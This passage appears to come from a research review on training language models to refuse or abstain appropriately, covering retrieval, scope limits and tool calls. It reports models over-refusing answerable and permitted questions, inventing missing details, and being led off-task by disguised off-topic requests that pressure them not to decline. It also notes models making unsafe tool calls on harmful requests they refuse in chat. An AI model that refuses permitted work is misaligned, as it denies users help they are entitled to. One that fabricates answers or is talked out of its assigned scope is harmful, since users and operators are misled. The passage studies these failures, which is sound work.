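Many assistants search for documents and place them in the prompt before answering. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tests what happens when most or all of those documents lack the answer. The researchers first sampled 16 answers to each question without providing documents, to establish what a model could answer unaided. They then repeated the questions with ten documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer, and again with nine such documents and one that contained the answer.

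The researchers compared the original Qwen2.5 7B with two fine-tuned versions. R-Tuning trained the model on questions alone. In-context fine-tuning used the same questions but added irrelevant documents to each prompt, and it trained the model to give the correct answer to questions it could answer and to say "I don't know" to the rest. Each cell in the table shows the share of questions refused, first among those the original model could answer unaided and then among those it couldn't. These shares are calculated from the published rates.

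| Model | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% / 7% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 17% / 29% |

With ten irrelevant documents, the original model refused questions at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. R-Tuning raised the refusal rate from 37% to 76% on questions the model didn't know and from 36% to 68% on questions it did. A test made up only of questions the model didn't know would not have shown the second increase.

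The model trained with irrelevant documents was much better at judging which questions to refuse. If we treat the questions the original model couldn't answer unaided as the ones it would get wrong, the Refusal Index with ten irrelevant documents is about 0.03 for the original model, 0.14 for R-Tuning and 0.46 for in-context fine-tuning. The rates are consistent with a test of only 300 questions, so the difference between the original model and R-Tuning could be chance, but in-context fine-tuning scores clearly higher than both.

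In-context fine-tuning did worse when one of the documents in the prompt contained the answer. The fine-tuned model refused 23% of these questions, while the original model refused none. The fine-tuning prompts had never included a document with the answer, so the model had learned to rely on its memory and ignore the documents.

Whether a refusal in the middle column is a mistake depends on the assistant's job. The study counts it as one if the model could already answer the question. But the dishwasher manufacturer might want answers only from the manual, because the model could otherwise give advice meant for another machine that would damage this one. The assistant should then refuse whenever the manual has no answer, even if the model could give a correct one. Training for that policy would need different labels from R-Tuning's, which depend on what the model can answer unaided.

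The researchers also tried deciding outside the model when it should refuse. Their method measures how uncertain the model is without documents and how much that changes when it receives them, then uses both measurements to estimate whether the model's own knowledge or the documents can supply the answer. Refusal is an option only if neither seems to. With ten irrelevant documents, the in-context version's over-refusal rate was 46.2% with a single uncertainty threshold and 17.6% with this method. The share of replies that were either correct answers or justified refusals rose from 67.3% to 72.9%.

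### Better labels and finer rewards

*Purging the Gray Zone* (April 2026) tackles much the same problem as static conflict, but uses a probe to find the doubtful examples. Its method, GeoDe, first trains a logistic regression probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's last-layer activations whether it will answer correctly. If x is the activation vector and the probe's boundary is where w · x + b = 0, the signed distance of a new question from the boundary is

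d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

The researchers keep only the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary on either side, so a lucky guess near the boundary no longer becomes an example of knowledge. Questions on the positive side keep their correct answers, and those on the negative side get "I don't know".

With Llama 3 8B, this raised the combined score from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. With Qwen3 8B, the scores rose from 75.0 to 77.6 and from 58.7 to 61.6. These gains are modest, and cleaner labels may not raise the scores much further. Qwen still scored 73.2 on TriviaQA when trained on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, where the probe was barely better than chance. A simpler filter, which uses no probe and keeps only questions the model gets right in all ten attempts or in none, scored 76.2.

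The study also tested the Llama model with documents that contained the answer. Before refusal training, the model was right on 71.2% of the questions and wrong on 28.8%. The better of two GeoDe versions, which reads the activations after the model's answer instead of before it, was right on 55.8% and wrong on 9.2%, and refused the remaining 35%. The study counts many of these refusals as correct because the model had previously misread the documents, but a user would still see an assistant fail to find an answer that was in the prompt.

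An and Xu (October 2025) replace fixed labels with a reward based on the model's current answers, which also avoids the stale targets that cause dynamic conflict. The model answers each question ten times. It earns the reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers, including that one, have the same meaning, and "unsure" otherwise.

Suppose seven of a model's ten answers to a question name the same pump supplier and the other three each name a different one. R-Tuning's entropy variant would give the whole question one label. An and Xu reward the model for being sure of the seven matching answers and unsure of the other three.

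The table shows combined scores for Llama 3 8B, trained on ParaRel in every row but the first. The first row gives the model's score without this training, using the higher-scoring of two prompts that invite refusals or expressions of doubt. The third row (SFT) and fourth row (RL) both use the spread of meanings across the ten answers as one overall measure of uncertainty.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
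|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two prompts | 69.3 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| SFT, one uncertainty score per question | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| RL, one uncertainty score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| An and Xu's method | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning was the best method on the dataset used for training but was worse than a prompt on the other three. On TriviaQA, it reduced the share of correct answers from 68.4% before training to 26.3%, whereas An and Xu's method kept it at 61.7%. Their method also had a higher F1 for refusing on TriviaQA (62.0 against 51.5), so it didn't improve the combined score just by answering more questions. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5 7B, where R-Tuning scored 82.7 on ParaRel and 54.4 on TriviaQA, while An and Xu's method scored 76.6 and 81.1.

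Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came from using RL. Switching from SFT to RL with one uncertainty score per question added 17 points for Llama, and changing to An and Xu's reward added another six. On Natural Questions, the two steps contributed about equally.

The training questions also seem to matter a great deal. Llama 3 8B trained with R-Tuning scored 43.5 on Natural Questions when An and Xu used ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about a fixed set of relations, and 58.7 when the GeoDe paper used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The two studies judge answers differently, so the gap is approximate, but it supports the view that the variety of training questions determines how well refusals transfer.

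### Refusals that also contain an answer

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that take images as well as text. Its 900 questions can't be answered from the accompanying image because they depend on something outside it, make a false assumption, ask for a subjective opinion or describe something too vaguely. Without refusal training or an instruction to refuse, the models declined 13.9% to 34.7% of the questions.

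SFT on similar questions raised these refusal rates to between 87.7% and 94.9%. ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raised them to between 83.9% and 94.2%. But many of the replies both refused and attempted an answer. For example, a model asked what a driver is holding below the edge of a photograph might say that the image doesn't show it and then suggest a phone. After SFT, the highest share of mixed replies was 30.8% for the smallest model and at least 17.7% for the other two. Refusals still increased when these replies were excluded, so the models had learned to decline more often. However, the refusal rates overstate how often they withheld an answer.

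The untrained models' choices also depended heavily on where an instruction appeared. Suresh and colleagues told the models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about eight percentage points for two models and raised them by 15 for the third. The move also reversed the decision to answer or refuse for 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model. A model that was judging the evidence in the image should have been much more consistent, since neither the image nor the question had changed.

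The overall refusal rate can hide changes in which questions a model refuses. When researchers told Qwen2.5-VL 7B to refuse only harmful requests, its refusal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, but 6.3% of the questions went from an answer to a refusal and 7.9% went from a refusal to an answer.

To check for needless refusals after training, the researchers asked the models to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and none of the trained versions refused. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, didn't change significantly. These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but a model could still have learned to describe pictures and answer multiple-choice questions while declining most open questions about a detail. Testing for that would take answerable questions of the same kind about the same images, such as what colour the driver's car is when the car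 is in plain view.

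## Whether refusals hold when a request resembles the assigned task

An off-task request can look like an assistant's normal work. Suppose an assistant answers questions about a dishwasher manual. A student might take a homework problem about water flowing through a pipe and reword it to be about the dishwasher's inlet hose. Every noun in the request could come from the manual, but the student wants the assistant to do physics homework.

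The strongest test of whether a model relies on unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse is a request like the homework problem, which uses the assigned task's vocabulary for a different purpose. A model that relies on this cue should answer, while one that has learned what its job is should still refuse. A request for a wedding poem is a weaker test because a model can recognise it by its vocabulary alone.

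### Off-topic questions in familiar wording

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that tells bank customers how to activate a card or check a balance. Each prompt lists what the assistant should and shouldn't do, gives a sentence for declining anything else, and includes a warning about attempts to change the model's instructions. The researchers gave these prompts to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

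The off-topic questions are 3,351 short questions from the MMLU exams. The models received each question undisguised and also in versions that Llama 3.3 70B had reworded, one per assistant, to look like a routine task in that assistant's field. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 permitted questions for each assistant, and three people checked that they fell within that assistant's job.

Lei and colleagues found that three large models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma 3 27B, failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of the plain questions and 82.96% of the reworded ones. For the 12 models in the main English results, two from each of six families, the average failure rates were 30.3% for plain questions and 74.2% for reworded ones. In their introduction, Lei and colleagues report that models on average fail to detect 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of the reworded ones, but both figures come from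 the three large models rather than all 20, and 70.72 is the number of percentage points by which those models' average refusal rate fell with the rewording.

Each model also gets an overall score. If A is the percentage of permitted questions that it answers, and R is the plain average of its two refusal rates, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B answered 99.05% of the permitted questions and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones, but only 28.70% of the reworded ones. R is therefore (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

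Averaging the two refusal rates before computing the score reduces the effect of the lower one. A model that refused 64% of each kind of question would get the same score. The harmonic mean of all three figures would be 54.5. Qwen would score 99.2 with only the plain questions and 44.5 with only the reworded ones, so the single score describes neither case well.

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
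|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

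Mistral and Qwen have similar scores but would behave very differently in use. Mistral correctly refused far more of the reworded questions than Qwen did, but it also refused more than a quarter of the permitted ones.

The last four models in the table are closed, and two of them did very well, so not all language models have this weakness. But Lei and colleagues also reworded an off-topic coding question further, in a way they don't disclose, and show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus answering it.

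### What the rewording changes

The reworded questions resemble the assigned task more than the plain ones do, but they are also much longer and include pressure on the assistant not to decline. A model might recognise that a question is off-topic and answer it anyway because of that pressure.

The wording also made the questions harder to answer. Five models' accuracy fell from 81–85% to 67–71% on questions reworded for the banking assistant. Each model gave the same answer to both versions only about three-quarters of the time, even though an automatic check had found the same content in 98.55% of the pairs. Some failures to refuse may therefore come from models losing track of the question.

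Translation also changed the results. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.7% of the reworded questions in English, 39.6% in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi, but about 99% of the plain questions in all three languages. The content was meant to be the same in each language, so a model responding only to content should have refused at more similar rates.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused ten times as many reworded questions as plain ones, perhaps because the pressuring language was itself a cue to refuse. None of the permitted questions were written in the same long, insistent form, so a model could refuse every reworded question just by declining anything written that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 could have earned their high scores like this. A fairer test would put permitted questions into the same form and check that the model still answered them.

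Lei and colleagues also tested how much of the system prompt the models needed by adding its eight sections one at a time. With the first four sections, which in the banking prompt cover the assistant's role, its tasks, and what it may and may not do, Mistral refused 98.5% of the plain questions but only 31.3% of the reworded ones. The fifth section warns about manipulation and about off-topic requests bundled into banking questions. Adding it raised Mistral's refusal rate on the reworded questions to 72.5%, Gemma's from 4.4% to 21.1%, and Phi-4's from 7.6% to 25.5%. Stating the limits of the job evidently wasn't enough for these models, and it helped to warn them that off-topic requests might be disguised.

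Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, answered one reworded off-topic question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral's refusal rate hardly changed on plain questions but fell from 92.9% to 29.2% on reworded ones.

### Reminding the model of its job

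Lei and colleagues tried two short additions after the user's message. One tells the model to disregard the text above, return to its system prompt and decide whether to respond. The other asks the model to reduce the query to its simplest form before deciding. Each cell below shows the share of permitted questions answered, then the share of reworded off-topic questions refused.

| Model | No addition | Restate the query | Return to the task |
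|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% / 24.0% | 88.6% / 73.3% | 86.2% / 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% / 27.8% | 90.8% / 75.1% | 84.4% / 80.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.1% / 76.4% | 76.3% / 89.4% | 79.7% / 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% / 18.2% | 92.7% / 19.5% | 37.1% / 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |

The reminder about the task raised Llama's overall score by 41 points, to 95.0, and barely increased its refusals of permitted questions. Llama could evidently already distinguish most of the reworded questions from permitted ones without further training, but wasn't using that ability when it replied. Both additions also require the model to write "Yes" or "No" before its answer, so part of the gain may come from making it decide first.

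The reminder made Gemma decline most of its permitted questions, and its overall score fell. It similarly reduced the share of permitted questions that Mistral answered in Hindi, from 66.6% to 18.6%. Developers would need to test the reminder on the exact model and language they use.

Lei and colleagues also looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the limits of its assigned task. They gave the model the same permitted questions under two system prompts, one with the real rules and one with the rules reversed, and computed the direction from the differences in activations. When Qwen-3 4B acted as a banking assistant, adding this direction raised its refusal rate on reworded questions from 24.2% to 45.2%, but lowered the share of permitted questions it answered from 97.1% to 91.4%.

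This is weak evidence of a general signal for off-task requests. The researchers computed a separate direction for each assistant and reported only the best layer and strength. The percentages are consistent with only about 64 off-topic questions of each kind. One of the three models, Ministral 8B, gave the best results when the direction was subtracted instead of added, which we wouldn't expect if the direction meant the same thing in every model.

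### Instructed models and fine-tuned ones

The main limitation of these results is that the models were given their task only in a prompt and were not fine-tuned to keep to it. The results therefore show that instructions alone often fail, as the system-prompt baseline in the scoping study did. They do not show whether refusal training teaches a model to rely on cues.

In an appendix, Lei and colleagues report fine-tuning two models. They made 2,000 training examples for ten assistants, half with permitted questions and half with off-topic ones. They trained each model to answer permitted questions as it had without a system prompt, and to answer off-topic ones with a fixed refusal.

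After training, Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 35.5% on the reworded questions but fell from 94.2% to 53.6% on the plain ones. Qwen-3 4B almost stopped refusing. Its rate fell from 59.6% to 2.9% on plain questions and from 9.1% to 6.4% on reworded ones. The overall score dropped for both models.

These results are hard to interpret. Models that had learned to rely on off-topic vocabulary should have kept refusing the plain questions, which contain plenty of it. The answers written without a system prompt may instead have taught the models to behave like general assistants. Lei and colleagues don't report whether the fine-tuned models refused off-topic questions for the ten assistants used in training, so the training itself may have failed. In the scoping study, supervised fine-tuning readily taught models to refuse familiar kinds of request.

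No other published study appears to have tested these reworded questions on a model fine-tuned to stay within its scope. CantTalkAboutThis comes closest. Its fine-tuned models refused most of the experts' off-topic banking messages, but the experts hadn't disguised those messages as part of the assistant's job.

The Qwen models provide indirect evidence that how a developer trains a model to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning before replying makes models more vulnerable. The 8B, 14B and 32B models, which can reply with or without reasoning, fit that conclusion, refusing 16% to 46% of the reworded questions without reasoning and 4% to 6% with it. But Alibaba also released separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of its 4B and 30B models, and the reasoning versions refused far more of the questions, at 49.1% against 9.1% for the 4B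 and 93.1% against 24.0% for the 30B.

### Requests that no tool can serve

Some assistants can also call software tools. The model writes a function's name and input values, and other software runs the function. The dishwasher assistant might have a tool that looks up the price of a spare part. If a customer asks when her part will arrive, none of the assistant's tools can answer her, but the model might call the price tool anyway or invent a tool for tracking deliveries.

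The usual test is the irrelevance category of the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025). In one item, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reprints, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only tool calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model passes if it doesn't call the tool, so it could pass without refusing the request, by replying that the area is 25 square metres.

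Developers can make refusal examples for tools from ordinary training data. *APIGen* (2024) describes generating examples in which the tools don't fit the query, with an instruction to point this out and refuse. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) took 7,500 examples from a set of 60,000, removed the correct tool from the list and made an empty list of calls the target. If nothing replaces the missing tool, the list of tools gets shorter, or becomes empty if it held only one. A model could learn to refuse whenever the list is short or empty, just as it could learn to refuse whenever a passage is missing.

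On the BFCL irrelevance test, the 7-billion-parameter Hammer model correctly made no call 72.9% of the time. In a separate test where a tool was relevant, it called one on 92.7% of the questions. xLAM-7B, trained on APIGen's data, scored 79.8% and 80.5% on the same two tests. This comparison doesn't show which refusal examples were better, because the models have different starting points and the relevance figures are consistent with a test of only 41 questions.

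In a more controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 examples and varied the share that had the correct tool removed. As that share grew, a 1.5B model got better at not calling a tool when none fitted, but worse at making correct calls. It did best overall at about 10%, though they warn that other models may need a different share.

They also found direct evidence that models use names as cues. When they replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings, a small xLAM model became much worse at choosing tools and filling in their parameters, even though the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Such a model could call a tool because its name resembles the request, without checking what the tool does. The Hammer models were trained with random names, so they had to rely on the descriptions, and their performance fell much less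 in the same test.

### Tools that almost fit

Many of the mismatches in BFCL's irrelevance test are as obvious as the one about the triangle. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a harder test from near-miss examples. They gave a language model a tool's description and asked it for a related question that the tool couldn't answer. For example, an assistant that can search a database of student records might get a question about a student's grades.

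The test has four possible replies: a tool call, a request for missing information, an admission that the model can't answer, and a direct answer. The researchers kept only questions that need a tool, such as ones about live data, so a direct answer is always made up. They measured which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

They then trained two models on similar examples. The training questions used APIGen's tools and the test questions used BFCL's, so the models were tested on a different collection of tools. Besides SFT, they tried a form of preference training similar to DPO. In the table, correct calls are counted only on BFCL questions where a tool fits, and the When2Call score is an F1 averaged over the kinds of reply.

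| Model and training | No call when no BFCL tool fits | Correct calls on BFCL | When2Call score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool training | 41.1% | 57.9% | 29.7 |
| 4B, SFT with refusal examples | 67.5% | 51.7% | 48.1 |
| 4B, preference training | 77.4% | 54.0% | 51.0 |
| 8B, ordinary tool training | 36.3% | 62.2% | 31.9 |
| 8B, SFT with refusal examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 49.4 |
| 8B, preference training | 78.1% | 62.5% | 52.4 |

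These results, especially those on BFCL's irrelevance questions, are good evidence of transfer to other tools. The same language model wrote the unanswerable questions for both the When2Call training set and its test, and might have left the same quirks in each, whereas BFCL's irrelevance questions came from a different source.

SFT made both models call suitable tools too rarely. Preference training reduced this problem for the 4B model and eliminated it for the 8B model. But the preference data also included many examples that contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, so the improvement may come as much from those examples as from the training method.

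The researchers also tried a cruder kind of refusal example, pairing tools at random with unrelated requests. This improved the 4B model's When2Call results too, so refusal training evidently can transfer to near misses without near-miss examples. However, the model then called tools too rarely.

A model that does well on obvious mismatches between a request and its tools may still do badly on close ones. xLAM-7B made no call on 79.8% of BFCL's irrelevance questions but scored only 31.5 on When2Call, where it tended to make up an answer or ask for more information rather than admit that it couldn't answer. A test that checks only whether the model called a tool would miss those made-up answers. GPT-4 Turbo had the opposite pattern, scoring 35.6% on BFCL's irrelevance questions and 64.6 on When2Call, although its When2Call result is only roughly comparable because it was scored differently.

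*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to find tools that almost fit. The researchers search for the 20 tools most similar to a request, have a language model remove any that could fulfil it, and keep the closest of the rest as distractors beside the correct tool. A developer could turn these into near-miss refusal examples by removing the correct tool. The dishwasher assistant would then see the request for a delivery date beside tools for prices, stock levels and returns, and would have to read what each one does.

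A model that reliably refuses requests in chat may still act on them when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that five open models refused in chat led to unsafe calls when the models had tools. The study didn't include off-task requests, but a manufacturer that lets its assistant order parts should test the assistant's orders as well as its replies.

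## What later training does to learned refusals

The dishwasher manufacturer may want to train its assistant again after teaching it to refuse, perhaps to make it reason through faults step by step. If every new example ends in an answer, the model can lower its loss by becoming less likely to refuse any request. Song, Shi and Zhao found that ordinary RL on solvable maths problems had this effect, and they prevented it by mixing in unsolvable ones. Other stages of training can also weaken refusals, though often only for some kinds of question.

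### How abstention changes from stage to stage

The broadest measurements come from AbstentionBench, for which Kirichenko and colleagues gathered more than 35,000 questions. They use six reasons to abstain, which are the five listed earlier with underspecified questions split into two groups: those whose context lacks a necessary detail and those whose intent is unclear. For example, a question about a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram lacks a necessary detail if it doesn't give the dog's weight. A small language model judges whether each reply abstains. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models may not mean much.

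The 20 models tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's leading models. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions about unknowable things to almost zero on medical questions that omitted the patient's details. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally often on average.

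Size mattered more in a test that Liang and colleagues drew mostly from the same datasets. Qwen2.5 models refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions at 3 billion parameters, 47.2% at 7 billion and 56.9% at 32 billion, while needless refusals fell from 18.8% to 11.5%. But a refusal counted only if the model wrote "I don't know" inside a prescribed marker, so the larger models may only have been better at following the format.

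Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of each training stage by testing Tülu 3, a series based on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. The stages were SFT, DPO, and then RL on maths problems and instructions whose results a program can check. For most reasons to abstain, abstention increased during SFT and DPO, but it fell sharply during SFT when the context lacked a detail. Abstention then decreased during RL.

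The researchers suspect that the SFT data contained few questions with missing context. It did contain examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies part of AbstentionBench, which may explain some of the gains elsewhere. Both points fit the view that the result depends on the variety of the training data, because the model learned to abstain for the reasons its training covered and became more willing to answer when a detail was missing.

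Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. The researchers made most of the unanswerable questions there by deleting everything before the final sentence, so the gap should have been easy to notice. The reasoning models often invented the missing details instead of abstaining. Letting one of them, s1, reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but it abstained no more often, and less often on one maths set.

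The models' reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain also increased abstention, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that are correct). Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if training had removed that ability altogether, the prompt's selective effect would be hard to explain. The models may have kept much of the ability but become less likely to act on it.

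Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two DeepSeek models. On Abstain-QA, the reasoning model R1 refused only 9.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 31.2% for the chat model V3. R1 also refused fewer answerable questions (0.2% compared with 4.3%), as we would expect if it had become less likely to refuse in general.

There is less evidence about newer models. In a 2026 comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of one small 2026 model, Qwen3.5-2B, on ordinary instructions, and it then abstained on 47.5% of the unanswerable questions in a subset of AbstentionBench. That result may not apply to much larger models or to Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-2B.

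### Deleting, reweighting or rewriting examples

In the study where they replaced 2.5% of the training replies with refusals, Luo and colleagues also tested other ways to change the same examples. To choose the examples, they estimated an influence score for each example z in their fine-tuning set, which held 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the model's average log-probability of abstaining on 300 separate questions, L(z) is the training loss on the example, and H is the curvature of the total training loss. Giving the example slightly more weight should make abstention more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

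In one example with a positive score, the prompt asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. In one with a negative score, the prompt asks whether two named pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them anyway.

The researchers took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, changed one group at a time, and retrained the models from the same starting point. They tried deleting the examples, doubling their weight, and replacing each reply with one of 80 general-purpose abstentions. Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and using other weights or more examples didn't help. Replacing the replies worked, and worked better with more examples.

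Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, then its precision.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 / 66.3 | 38.5 / 66.3 | 43.0 / 63.1 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 / 74.6 | 47.6 / 67.2 | 56.1 / 69.4 | 63.2 / 63.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 / 72.5 | 47.5 / 72.3 | 62.8 / 66.0 | 49.3 / 71.7 |
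| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 / 77.0 | 50.2 / 72.7 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 63.3 / 67.7 |

Rewriting the selected examples, 2.5% of the training data, raised abstention by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for the same number of random examples. Rankings from the smallest model also usually beat random selection on the other three models, so a developer could use a small model to choose the examples.

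The over-refusal penalty is larger than Luo and colleagues suggest when they call it "minor". For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, OLMo2-7B originally abstained correctly on 47 and needlessly on about 14 answerable ones. After the researchers replaced the replies to the lowest-scoring examples, those numbers rose to 63 and about 30, so the model gained about one needless abstention for each additional correct one. Reported accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 70.0%. Needless abstentions probably rose partly because the researchers replaced the reply to every selected example, whether or not its question had an answer.

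Since deletion failed, the manufacturer probably can't protect its assistant's refusals just by removing examples of guessing from the next training set. The thousands of ordinary examples that remain presumably teach the model to answer too. Correcting the guesses looks more promising, provided that someone checks which questions are really unanswerable.

When the researchers rewrote the highest-scoring examples, abstention often rose a lot early in training and then declined as training continued. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples often had a slower effect that was still growing late in training, though not for Gemma. These runs mixed refusals with ordinary examples from the start, so they don't show how quickly a finished model would lose its refusals in later training.

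### Rewarding the reason for a refusal

Liang and colleagues included unanswerable questions in both stages of training for Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples based on AbstentionBench questions, with reasoning and replies written by DeepSeek-V3. When a question had no answer, the target reply said so and then identified what was missing or asked for it. They then used RL on maths problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, about 30% of them unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for giving the right reason.

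The table shows the percentages for several versions on the study's main test. In the third column, a refusal counts only if the model also gave the right reason.

| Model | Unanswerable refused | Refused with right reason | Answerable refused | Answerable correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| RL only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
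| SFT, then RL (Abstain-R1) | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 8.5 | 78.6 |

The refusals learned in SFT became more frequent after RL, and the model also answered slightly more of the answerable questions correctly. Some of the increase in refusals comes from unsolvable maths problems in the test, which resemble those used for RL. Needless refusals rose too, by three percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, refused fewer unanswerable questions but did far better on the answerable ones.

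Checking the reason for a refusal is a stronger test than checking for a stock phrase because the right reason varies with the question. A dishwasher assistant that refuses whenever a greeting is missing will get full marks for "I don't know" on many unanswerable questions, but to earn marks for the reason, it has to identify that the customer left out the error code. Judged by the number of refusals, the RL-only version looks almost as good as Abstain-R1, but it gave the right reason for only 13% of its correct refusals, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1.

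A low score for giving the right reason is harder to interpret. The RL-only version refused 12.5% of answerable questions, so it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions at least as well as Abstain-R1 did. It may have detected the flaws without having learned to describe them. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right reason on 2.3% of unanswerable questions at first and on 36.7% once its prompt included five worked examples, although its refusal rate barely changed. Its original score seems to have been low mostly because nobody had shown it what kind of explanation to give.

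The reward for reasons added less than SFT did. Without that reward, the model still gave the right reason on 50.2% of unanswerable questions. The check on reasons compares the model's explanation with one reference explanation, so it could reject a valid reason that the reference leaves out. A model can also give a correct reason even if it refused on some other basis.

### When refusals take over or disappear

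Including refusals in the reward doesn't guarantee a stable balance between attempting and refusing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between them for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. In principle, the model should attempt a task when its chance of success is above c and fall back otherwise.

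In practice, models trained with standard RL often learned only to attempt the task or only to abstain. The researchers trained a small network to reach the goal in a maze or retreat to a safe square. With c at 0.3 or more, it soon retreated every time. With c at 0.1, it stopped retreating. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on maths with c at 0.4, eventually abstained on every training problem.

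Once a model almost always falls back, nearly all its attempts earn the same reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error, standard RL maximises p_S + c·p_F. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

Suppose c is 0.4, and the model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and fails 1%. Moving one percentage point from fallback to success adds 0.006 to the standard objective but about 0.42 to the new one, because the logarithm rises steeply near zero. The new objective therefore pushes the model much more strongly towards attempting the task again.

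The logarithm also makes the model take more risks on hard problems. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. When p is above c, both objectives are highest if the model always attempts the problem. When p is below c, the standard objective is highest if the model never attempts it, while the new one is highest if the model attempts it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), which is 22% when c is 0.8 and p is 0.1.

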